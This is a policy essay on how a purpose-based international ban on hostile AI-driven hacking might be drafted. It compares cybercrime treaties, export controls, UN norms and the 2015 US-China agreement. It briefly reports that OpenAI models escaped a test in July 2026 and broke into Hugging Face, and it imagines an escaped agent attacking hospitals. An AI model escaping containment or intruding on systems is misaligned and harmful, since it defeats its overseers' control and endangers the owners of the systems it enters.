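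The purpose test is still useful despite this strong objection. Suppose the hospital's managers find that someone has copied its patient records and deleted the originals. Even without knowing who did it, they can check whether they hired anyone to test the network. If they did not, the intrusion was unauthorised, and the deletion suggests that the intruder meant harm. They would need to identify the intruder to decide whether a government had broken a treaty or a criminal gang had broken the law, and to hold anyone responsible. Attribution is therefore more important for enforcing a purpose-based ban than for defining what it prohibits.

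The experts also described where they thought the comparison with chemicals fails. One pointed out that a military chemical programme needs a large infrastructure, while a cyber programme might need only "one laptop". Another thought that countries with serious cyber capabilities could realistically agree on which targets were acceptable. Such an agreement would be another rule about use, and a fairly narrow one, but negotiators would not have to define a weapon.

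Reinhold and colleagues concluded that an agreement should regulate behaviour and its results, and that it would need an independent and credible way to identify attackers. They were fairly optimistic about attribution, because investigators now regularly trace attacks to their source, which many experts had considered nearly impossible about ten years earlier. They were much less optimistic about governments. The interviewees brought up political obstacles and the lack of definitions far more often than other problems. One explained that governments are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them and fear that rivals would sign a treaty and cheat.

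Pleil put the conclusion more bluntly in ESMT Berlin's press release *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). She said that controls on cyberweapons or other technology would not work, and that experts saw no chance of verifying them because inspections would be too intrusive. Her co-author Reinhold is less pessimistic in his dissertation, where he also develops technical measures, including a way for rival governments to reduce their stocks of vulnerabilities together.

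The study is useful mainly for the arguments it collected. The appendix does not give the number of experts on each side. All ten came from wealthy Western countries, and most had a background in political science, with few from science or technology. Some of the literature used in the study, including Geers's article, came from the same small circle as the interviewees, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. The interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before AI models could carry out a long intrusion on their own.

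### What AI researchers have borrowed

Research on AI treaties has also drawn on the chemical treaty, but more for its institutions than for its definition of chemical weapons. In *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They looked at each agreement's aims, its institutions' powers, how members govern it and cases where members broke the rules. Their lessons for AI include ones on verification, enforcement, the balance of power between members and the protection of secrets.

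These lessons would be useful to anyone designing an OPCW for AI. But they would apply equally to a treaty that limited how much computing power a company could use to train a model. Such a treaty would not need a purpose test, because inspectors could check compliance without asking what the model was for.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have recently discussed AI hacking at a high level. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The two sides prepared to discuss AI again in September, when President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington.

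*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) summarises two press reports on what each side wanted. Nikkei Asia reported that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list, while China wanted to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips. According to Reuters, the Americans proposed that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information that could help stop AI-linked attacks before they spread. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and neither agenda was final.

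If Reuters was right, the American proposal had little in common with the chemical treaty. Members of that treaty have to pass laws that bind their companies, and international inspectors check the larger plants. Under the reported proposal, the laboratories would have supervised themselves. The proposal also would not have addressed hacking by the two governments' intelligence agencies and armed forces.

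American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

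The United States and China planned to hold their next round of talks in November, but had not yet done so by 17 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

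None of this bans AI cyberattack. The September statements set up ways to talk but do not prohibit any kind of hacking, whereas in 2015 the two governments promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for their companies' benefit.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test network and starts breaking into American hospitals. The channel would let Beijing warn Washington quickly, which might stop American officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But if a Chinese intelligence agency had sent the agent to steal medical records, Beijing would have no reason to warn anyone and would not be breaking any promise it made in September. The same would be true of Washington if an American agency hacked Chinese hospitals.

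A warning channel was probably easier for governments to accept than a ban, because they can set one up without agreeing on which kinds of hacking are lawful. They will still have to decide which incidents deserve a warning. If their officials start to distinguish accidents from crimes and from deliberate state attacks, they will be making some of the judgments that a purpose-based ban would require.

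## Do purpose-based rules on hacking already exist, and have they worked?

Police and courts already have to tell lawful hacking from criminal hacking. In 2001 most European governments, along with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which set out a common way to do this. It obliges its members to make hacking a crime and includes an offence for hacking tools that depends on what a tool is for. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. Russia and China have never joined.

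### Tools made for crime

The treaty's basic offences are breaking into a computer system, intercepting private data, damaging data and seriously hindering a system's work. All four require a person to act intentionally and "without right". The drafters' explanatory report, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), explains that the owner's permission gives a person that right. If a thief and a tester hired by a bank send the bank's server the same commands, only the thief commits a crime. Somebody who breaks into a hospital's network without permission, even to warn it about a flaw, commits the basic offence unless the country concerned has chosen to also require dishonest intent.

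Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program, even if the person has not yet broken into anything. The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the four offences, and the person must intend that use. For passwords and access codes, which have no design to examine, intent alone is enough.

The drafters argued at length about the first condition. They rejected a rule covering only programs designed exclusively or specifically for crime, because prosecutors might almost never have been able to prove a case. They also rejected covering every program, which would have left the accused's intent as the only test. They compromised on "primarily". The chemical treaty uses tests close to both rejected options, specific design for munitions and intent for toxic chemicals.

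Article 6 has a rough equivalent of the chemical treaty's quantity condition. Members may require a person to have a certain number of these items before possession becomes a crime, because the number helps to prove criminal intent. This makes sense for passwords, since few honest people have 5,000 that belong to strangers, but much less for programs, which anyone can copy for free.

The article also protects people who make or hold tools for lawful reasons, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A man who writes a program that locks victims' files and sells it to extortionists meets both conditions. A man who downloads an ordinary network scanner because he plans to rob a bank has the intent, but he has not committed the tools offence, because the scanner's main purpose is lawful. The same is true of a general-purpose AI model's main purpose. If somebody retrained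 a copy of the model to break into networks and advertised it to criminals, that copy would probably count as "adapted primarily" for crime.

Courts have been able to apply this test. Germany passed its version in 2007, and a security company's director, a university teacher and a Linux user complained to the Constitutional Court that it could make them criminals. The court dismissed their complaints in 2009. It held that the law covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it for criminal use, not merely if criminals could use it. There must also be outward evidence of that purpose, such as the program's design or advertising aimed at illegal users.

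In 2017, a British judge sentenced Adam Mudd to two years' detention for offences that included supplying Titanium Stresser, a program for knocking websites offline. Customers had used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. Mudd pleaded guilty, so the court didn't have to decide what the program was for, but he would have had difficulty presenting it as a testing tool.

Police can investigate someone like Mudd by seizing his computers, reading his messages to customers and following the payments. They cannot do this to a foreign intelligence agency, and the Budapest Convention is not meant to help them. Its explanatory report even describes interception as rightful if a government lawfully authorises it for national security.

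### A second treaty, still waiting for ratifications

The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had originally called for, on 24 December 2024. Article 11 repeats the Budapest Convention's offence for tools almost word for word, including the two conditions and the protection for authorised testing, but drops the option of requiring a minimum number of items (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025).

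*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Russia, China and Britain have signed, but the United States has not. India, which never joined the Budapest Convention, signed in September.

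Both treaties let members opt out of most of the tools offence, as long as they still outlaw selling or distributing stolen passwords and similar data. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists such a reservation by Azerbaijan, one of the three countries to ratify that treaty. It limits criminal liability for most of the offence to acts that cause serious harm. This defeats much of the offence's purpose, because a law against possessing tools is most useful before anyone has used them.

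Security researchers instead complain that the treaty's protection for testing is too narrow. Before governments adopted the treaty, the EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that it could criminalise researchers who look for flaws without asking the owner first. The news site CyberScoop carried a similar warning about mock attacks, but this one is weaker because mock attacks normally have the owner's permission, which makes them lawful. Many researchers, however, work independently on products and websites whose owners have never heard of them. Their protection under the treaty depends on whether their own country adds a requirement of dishonest intent.

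Governments will meet in January 2027 to discuss whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. China has proposed an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia has proposed one covering the criminal use of AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law first.

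Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty's wording is neutral about technology, so it can already cover crimes committed with AI. This seems right for intrusions, since a man who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network has gained access without right just as if he had typed the commands himself. It is less clear how the treaty applies if he never meant the agent to break in, because each of these offences requires intent.

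### What went wrong with a technical description

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments, now 42, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and require licences to export them. In 2013 they added tools for what they called intrusion software. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* traces the concern behind this to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using surveillance products from Western companies.

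To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The governments controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

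Experts who took part in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to restrict large commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use for legitimate work. But an official applying a technical description has to judge an item by what it does, and nearly every exploit makes a program carry out outside instructions. Explaining how to write one could therefore count as exporting controlled knowledge.

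Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's software in 2015 and wanted to send the company an explanation and a working exploit. Under a broad reading of the control, she might have needed a licence to send them. While she waited for it, someone else could have found the flaw and used it.

The American government published a draft rule in May 2015 to put the control into national law, and Learn Export Compliance describes a "deluge" of comments. Many commenters feared the rule would discourage honest research and make the country less secure, and the government paused it. By then every other member had introduced the control, according to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the American delegation and wrote about it in The Hill.

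Even a narrow reading of the controls produced odd results. A Wassenaar Arrangement presentation lists police malware and penetration testing software, which testers use to attack networks with permission, as examples of controlled items. It lists malware samples and open-source penetration testing software as examples of uncontrolled ones, because the controls do not apply to anything in the public domain. Two programs with the same features could therefore have a different legal status because one was free. It is easy to check whether a program is free, but free programs are also the easiest for criminals to get.

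In 2017 the members repaired the list-based control by agreeing on two main exemptions based on purpose. The controls on technical knowledge would no longer apply to reporting vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. The Texan researcher could now send her exploit without a licence, but she might still need one to teach a foreign surveillance company how to write the same exploit.

The United States went further in its own version, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain. Exporters can send many of the controlled items to most countries without a licence, unless they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the items against a computer system without its owner's permission. Because the rule includes "reason to know", an exporter cannot escape it simply by avoiding questions.

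### Judging software by its customer

The European Union applies a purpose test to surveillance products that are not on its export control list. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed to monitor people secretly by collecting or analysing data from computer and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if a national authority warns it that the buyer may intend to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter's own checks reveal such an intention, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

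Suppose a French company sells an unlisted program that secretly collects location data from phones. It has two foreign customers, a mountain rescue service that tracks its own staff's phones and a police unit known for arresting journalists. The program is the same in both sales, but only the sale to the police should cause concern. The authority can judge each sale by examining the customer, without having to read the code.

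This rule is probably the closest export law has come to the general-purpose criterion, but it depends heavily on what the exporter finds out. A company that checks its customers carefully may lose sales to one that does not. It also covers only secret surveillance of people, so the rule would not apply to a program designed solely to shut down a power station.

### Promises about power stations and hospitals

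These laws restrict individuals and companies. Governments have mostly accepted only voluntary norms for their own hacking. In July 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven such norms. One is that a state should not carry out or support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public.

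This norm depends on intent and effect and mentions no tools. Like other bans on use alone, it does not stop a government from spying on a foreign power company or planting code there for later sabotage.

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on the Ukrainian grid, and Russia denied involvement. Russia's expert had agreed to the norm five months before the 2015 attack, but it did not stop the attack. It included no procedure for investigating the attack or penalising whoever was responsible. The norm may have influenced other governments in ways nobody can observe.

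The norms remain voluntary, and governments are still discussing how to put them into practice. A new permanent UN forum held its first substantive meeting on 20–24 July 2026, with the norms on the agenda, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

### Rules for companies that sell hacking tools

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, including spyware, software flaws for sale and hackers for hire. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). Twenty-seven countries have signed the process's April 2025 code for governments, which is non-binding.

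The code contains something like the chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes. In the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), supporters undertake to use commercial tools themselves only when necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security, defence, investigating serious crime and cybersecurity. They also undertake to license exports only to a specific user and for a "defined lawful and legitimate purpose". In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, SIPRI's Brockmann (2026) advises governments on how to use export controls in this way.

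These purposes are defined much more loosely than the chemical treaty's. The words "such as" leave the list open, and a government that spies on a journalist will usually claim to be protecting national security. To prevent this, the code defines irresponsible use to include targeting people to violate their freedom of expression. But its test also refers to domestic law, international law, human rights and the UN norms. Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher whom Panagiotopoulos interviewed, says there is much debate about what each of these means in practice.

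Fourteen governments adopted guidelines for companies that sell hacking tools on 11 November 2026. Companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). The guidelines carry no penalties, so governments are supposed to apply pressure as buyers of the tools and through export licences. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reported that the United States backed the guidelines but human rights groups thought they fell short.

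There is little sign so far that the code for governments has worked. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, describes a study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handled these tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the signatory countries. A year or so is a short time to judge a code that governments have to turn into national policy. But important countries, including Israel and India, have stayed out, and the process does not cover hacking tools that governments develop themselves. Paulus thinks many governments are unlikely to accept any means of holding them to account, because they regard these tools as important to their security.

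### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The closest thing to a real test of a purpose-based rule on government hacking began in September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in Washington. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations, and they set up two high-level working groups and a hotline.

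The White House's written summary made the purpose test explicit by limiting the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover spying for military or political reasons, which is presumably why both governments could accept it. The United States also had little to give up, since it maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway.

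Suppose Chinese hackers copy the plans of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. Whether they have broken the promise depends on their intent. They have if they give the plans to a state-owned company that wants to sell a competing engine to airlines, but not if they give them to air force analysts who want to know how fast an American fighter can fly. The intrusion would look the same in both cases. If the company also makes engines for the air force, even a full record of where the files went might not show which purpose the theft served.

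The American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for the Chinese state, and counted 182 compromises of American targets since early 2013. In The Cipher Brief, a FireEye analyst gave a rough timeline of the active operations the company saw: more than 60 in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and a "relative handful" when the article was written.

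FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about, but it sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in their number. US Assistant Attorney General John Carlin confirmed that attacks had become fewer and more focused.

If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall since 2013 happened before the two presidents made their promise, so something else must have caused that part. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave Fortune (2016) three likely causes. His company Mandiant had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, American prosecutors had charged five of its officers in 2014, and the United States had threatened sanctions shortly before the agreement. FireEye's summary, reprinted on the blog Strategic Study India (2016), also mentions political and military reforms in China. President Xi was reorganising the army at the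 time, and he may have wanted to stop officers from hacking foreign companies for their own profit.

Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect or chose other victims. The Council on Foreign Relations considered both explanations a year after the agreement. It cited the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. An article in The Cipher Brief reported that many observers expected China's apparent compliance to be temporary. China had never admitted stealing trade secrets, so it gave up little by promising to stop.

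Even the intrusions FireEye saw after the agreement were hard to classify. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups based in China broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. These intrusions could have breached the agreement, or they might have been permitted spying, for example on defence contractors. A senior American official told Fortune that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant.

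The open accusations came in December 2018, when the United States charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with stealing secrets for a group known as APT10, which it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the charges, the group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer networks and used those companies' access to reach their clients. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment. Britain, which had made a similar agreement with China in October 2015, made the same accusation. China denied the accusations.

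The charges weaken FireEye's evidence of a decline, because prosecutors dated the campaign against network-management companies from about 2014. If they were right, at least some theft continued during the months when FireEye was seeing hardly any. Breaking in through a trusted supplier also helps hackers avoid notice. But one group's campaign does not show that Chinese theft as a whole had returned to its 2013 level. Most likely, China did reduce its more easily detected commercial hacking for a time, mainly because exposure and the threat of sanctions discouraged such hacking, and the agreement gave both governments a clear rule to cite.

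That line was useful even without inspectors. Lawfare argues that private security companies helped by providing evidence of whether the two sides were keeping their word. They could count intrusions without either government's consent, whereas the OPCW cannot inspect a hidden chemical factory without the consent of the government concerned. But the companies could not easily tell who had received the stolen files or why, and the agreement had no procedure for deciding whether a breach had occurred. So in 2018 the United States charged two individuals under its own criminal law. China does not extradite its citizens, so a court was unlikely to hear the evidence.

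## What would a purpose-based ban on hostile AI cyber use have to say?

The clause below is only an illustration of how governments could word a ban on hostile AI hacking if they modelled it on Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like Article II, it prohibits a broad class of conduct and exempts a closed list of purposes. Square brackets mark two optional purposes, as they would in a negotiating draft.

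> **1.** Each party undertakes never under any circumstances:
>
> (a) to carry out a hostile AI operation;
>
> (b) to develop, acquire, keep or transfer models, agents, exploits, destructive code or access to computer systems for use in such an operation;
>
> (c) to help, encourage or induce anyone else to do these things.
>
> **2.** A hostile AI operation is any use of an AI model or agent to enter, remain in or disrupt a computer system, except where intended for purposes not prohibited, as long as the operation's authorisation, targets and functions are consistent with such purposes.
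>
> **3.** Purposes not prohibited are:
>
> (a) research, software development and other peaceful purposes, on systems whose owners have given permission;
>
> (b) protecting a system, including by testing it, with its owner's permission;
>
> (c) law enforcement under a party's own law, on its own territory or with the consent of the state where the system is;
>
> [(d) collecting information without disrupting a system;]
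>
> [(e) any other purpose that does not involve disrupting a protected system.]
>
> **4.** Disrupting a system includes destroying or altering its data. Protected systems are those that run hospitals, water supplies and power supplies, and those that control nuclear weapons or warn of a nuclear attack.
>
> **5.** Each party shall take reasonable care, and require everyone under its jurisdiction to do the same, to prevent AI models and agents from entering or disrupting systems without permission.

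### Model, agent, exploit or operation

A drafter first has to decide what the ban applies to. A model is a poor choice because one copy serves many users at once, so it has no single purpose to judge. Chlorine also has many uses, but each cylinder is used for only one. If the ban treated models as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine, a company would have to vouch for the intentions of everyone who used its model. The publisher of an open-weight model could not even identify its users.

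An agent is a model with a goal, tools and access to other computers. It is a better candidate because its instructions often show what its operator wants. But an operator can create an agent for one attack and delete it an hour later, or divide the work among several agents and give none of them the whole plan. A rule about agents alone would also miss a person who used AI to write an exploit and carried out the rest of the attack by hand.

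Export officials have already learned that a rule about exploits can be badly suited to the people who repair software. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, divide malicious software into the part that spreads it, the exploit that gets it in and the payload that acts once inside, and suggest that arms control might focus more narrowly on payloads. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, gives a good reason for this, which is that only the payload determines whether an intrusion is spying or sabotage. But he also notes that a person with remote access sometimes does the payload's job. An AI agent can do it too, by deleting files with the same commands an administrator would use, which leaves no destructive program for investigators to find.

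The clause therefore applies to operations. An operation has a target, whose owner may or may not have given permission, and usually someone who intended a particular result. Models, exploits and access come under the ban when a party holds them for a hostile operation. The ban thus treats a general-purpose model much as the chemical treaty treats an ordinary military aircraft, which a government may own even though it could deliver gas.

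The clause covers any use of AI, however small, because a rule that applied only when AI did most of the work would lead to disputes over how much AI did. A victim's records may not show whether a person or a model was giving the commands, though speed is sometimes a clue. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the number of actions at roughly 17,000 in under two days. As human hackers use AI for more of their work, the clause would probably come to cover most government hacking.

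### Which acts to prohibit

Paragraph 1 copies most of the chemical treaty's promises, so a party can break it before any attack takes place. It omits the duty to destroy existing weapons because a government could delete an exploit in front of witnesses and keep another copy.

It also leaves out the chemical treaty's ban on military preparations. Martin Dahinden, a former Swiss ambassador to the United States, finds it hard to imagine how a country could develop effective protection without mastering attack (Dahinden, *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, 2022). A military unit that practises breaking into networks may be preparing to defend its own. Troops who train in gas masks could also be preparing for either attack or defence, but their training doesn't require them to practise using chemical weapons.

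The promise not to help others matters more for software than for chemicals, because a government can give an exploit to a criminal gang without losing its own copy. If the gang then used it in an attack, the government could deny having carried out the attack. Under paragraph 1(c), other governments would need to prove only that it gave the gang the exploit and for what purpose, though even that would be difficult.

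### Spying and war

Members of the chemical treaty gave up every military use of poisoning, so its drafters did not have to distinguish lawful gas attacks from unlawful ones. Governments have made no such decision about hacking. Most spy on other countries, and Lin observes that each considers its own spying beneficial and its rivals' harmful.

Many governments also regard hacking as a lawful way to fight a war. Tsagourias and Biggio start from the position that armed forces may use cyber weapons that comply with international humanitarian law, the rules on how to conduct war. They add that disabling a military command system may cause less suffering than destroying the building that houses it. This is a serious objection to copying the chemical ban, because an army forbidden to disable a radar station by hacking might bomb it instead.

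The bracketed purposes in paragraph 3, (d) and (e), allow three ways of dealing with this. If neither is included, the clause bans all unauthorised intrusion except for law enforcement. With (d), it permits spying but bans disruption. With (e), it bans only the disruption of protected systems. The table shows how each version would treat four operations carried out with AI.

| Operation | Intrusion ban | Disruption ban | Protected-systems ban |
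|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a foreign ministry's email | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Wiping a foreign film studio's computers in peacetime | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Switching off an enemy's air-defence radar in war | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Shutting down a hospital's network in war | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

**The intrusion ban** is the easiest to apply. An agent violates the ban as soon as it enters a system without permission, so nobody has to work out whether it came to read files or destroy them. Lin notes that victims usually cannot tell which. National laws against hacking already use a similar test.

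But most large powers would be in breach on the first day, and few would stop. A rule that everybody broke would also do little to protect hospitals, because a government accused of attacking one could reply that its accuser had broken the same rule by reading its diplomats' email. Governments would lose a means of checking compliance with other treaties as well, since they often depend on intelligence to learn about secret weapons programmes.

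**The disruption ban** is closer to how international law already works. Haataja explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that the legality of a cyber operation generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects. Dahinden suggests a ban on developing particularly dangerous cyber technologies, defined by their harmful effects because nobody can yet describe the technologies themselves. His precedent is the treaty against altering the environment as a weapon, for example by causing earthquakes or hurricanes.

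Drafters would still have to define disruption. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to hacking, counts a loss of function as damage only if someone has to replace components or reinstall the system. Tsagourias and Biggio think this is too narrow. They argue that the Shamoon malware, which deleted data from more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, would not count as a weapon under the manual's definition. Paragraph 4 avoids this result by including the destruction of data.

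War is a harder problem for the disruption ban. Dahinden considers a general ban on using cyber weapons unrealistic, partly because a country under attack would want to be able to retaliate in cyberspace before resorting to missiles. The drafters could exempt lawful wartime operations, but this would create a loophole that the chemical treaty doesn't have, because a government could build any tool in peacetime and say it was for a future war.

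Dahinden prefers a ban on first use because it would leave retaliation available. He compares it to the Geneva Protocol, which he thinks worked at least as much through fear of retaliation as through law. But the parties would have to agree on what counts as first use. A government that found foreign code in its power grid could claim that the other side had attacked first.

**The protected-systems ban** would not cover many attacks, including some that could ruin a company, but governments might accept it in war as well as in peace. Dahinden calls this approach de-targeting. He would extend it beyond civilian services to some military systems, such as nuclear command and early warning, because an attack on these could cause a dangerous escalation. For example, a commander who loses early-warning data may assume that missiles are on the way.

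He describes two ways to identify the protected systems. The parties could write a general definition, as in paragraph 4, or notify each other of specific systems. A general definition would cause disputes over cases such as a power station that supplies both a hospital and an air base. A list would be clearer, but it would reveal to rivals which systems a government most feared losing. Even the narrowest ban would require governments to give up some lawful attacks, because the law of war sometimes allows an army to attack a power station that serves the enemy's forces.

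Purpose (e) also removes much of the benefit of a closed list. If the clause permits almost every purpose, a suspected government can easily claim a permitted one, and its accusers then have to show that it meant to disrupt a protected system.

The protected-systems ban is still probably the best place to start. Dahinden's main lesson from nuclear arms control is that limited steps succeeded where a comprehensive plan had failed. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons if every other country renounced them and accepted strict inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries first agreed on smaller measures in 1963, including a hotline and a ban on most kinds of nuclear test. Parties to a narrow cyber agreement could similarly add more systems later or move to a disruption ban.

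### What could replace quantity as evidence?

Counting copies of a program would show very little about its owner's plans, so paragraph 2 replaces the chemical treaty's quantity condition with a test of whether an operation's authorisation, targets and functions fit its claimed purpose.

The owner's permission is the most useful substitute, and chemistry has nothing like it, because the people a tank of chlorine might harm don't give its holder written permission. A hired tester should have a contract, signed before the work began, that names the systems, dates and methods allowed. An investigator can compare the contract with a record of what the agent did, without guessing anyone's intent.

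A rule based on permission cannot distinguish spies from saboteurs, because both act without it. It can also be unclear who should give permission. Someone testing the security of hospital records stored on a cloud company's servers, for example, may need permission from both the hospital and the cloud company. A government might also have a front company authorise an attack on a system the front company did not own, though the real owner could expose this.

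Undisclosed exploits are the closest equivalent to a stock of chemicals. Suppose a security company found 30 serious flaws in the past year. It reported 28 to the software's makers within a week of finding them, and it found the other two yesterday. An intelligence agency also found 30 but reported none. Having two unreported flaws is consistent with trying to get software repaired, but the agency's 30 are not.

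However, the agency could say it holds all 30 flaws for spying, so it could keep them under any version of the clause that permits spying. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of danger, since one flaw in a common program can expose more computers than the other 29 together.

Exploits do run out in one sense. Lin points out that an attack usually reveals the flaw it used, and that the same exploit may fail once victims repair that flaw. A government planning a long campaign therefore has a reason to keep several exploits in reserve. It will have less reason to do so if AI agents can find a new flaw whenever their operators need one, and a small stock will then be poor evidence of peaceful plans.

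**Access inside foreign infrastructure** is better evidence because it involves a particular target. A spy has obvious reasons to be in a foreign ministry's mail server. Access to the computers that control a city's circuit breakers is much harder to explain, because they contain little useful information except for planning to cut the power. Such access is comparable to a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas, which no police force could need.

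**Destructive code**, if investigators find it, is even stronger evidence of a plan to attack rather than spy, because a program that wipes every disk on a network does not help anyone copy files. But its absence doesn't rule out a planned attack, because an intruder can send the code later through a connection that looks like one used for spying.

Evidence of rehearsals could also help show purpose. Lin explains that weapons meant to damage machinery may need to be tested on an accurate replica of the target. He gives the example of Stuxnet, which was tested at Dimona, an Israeli nuclear site, before it was used against Iran. While a power company has good reason to copy its own control room for training, an army would have more to explain if it copied a foreign one.

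### A coding model and a hired tester

The clause binds governments, which would have to apply it to companies and individuals through national laws, as members of the chemical treaty do. A company that sells a general coding model to millions of customers would comply with all three versions, even if the model could write exploits and a customer used it to rob a bank, because the hostile purpose would be the customer's.

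But if the company learned that a foreign sabotage unit was using the model and continued to supply the unit, its supply would count as help under paragraph 1(c), provided that what the unit planned to do was itself prohibited. If the unit trained its own copy of the model on the plans of a particular power grid, it would be holding that copy for a hostile operation, but the original model would remain lawful.

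An authorised testing agent is also lawful, within the limits of its authorisation. Suppose a bank hires a company to attack 40 of its servers, and the company's agent finds a stored password that opens a server belonging to a separate payments firm. The bank cannot authorise entry to that server. If the company tells the agent to enter anyway, the entry breaks the intrusion ban, but not the other two unless the agent disrupts something.

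The agent's functions must also fit the job. If the bank wanted to rehearse a ransom attack, the agent could reasonably lock 50 dummy files on a test machine, but not the bank's customer accounts, unless the bank had agreed to something very unusual.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, website owners rushed to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, turned them into working exploits.

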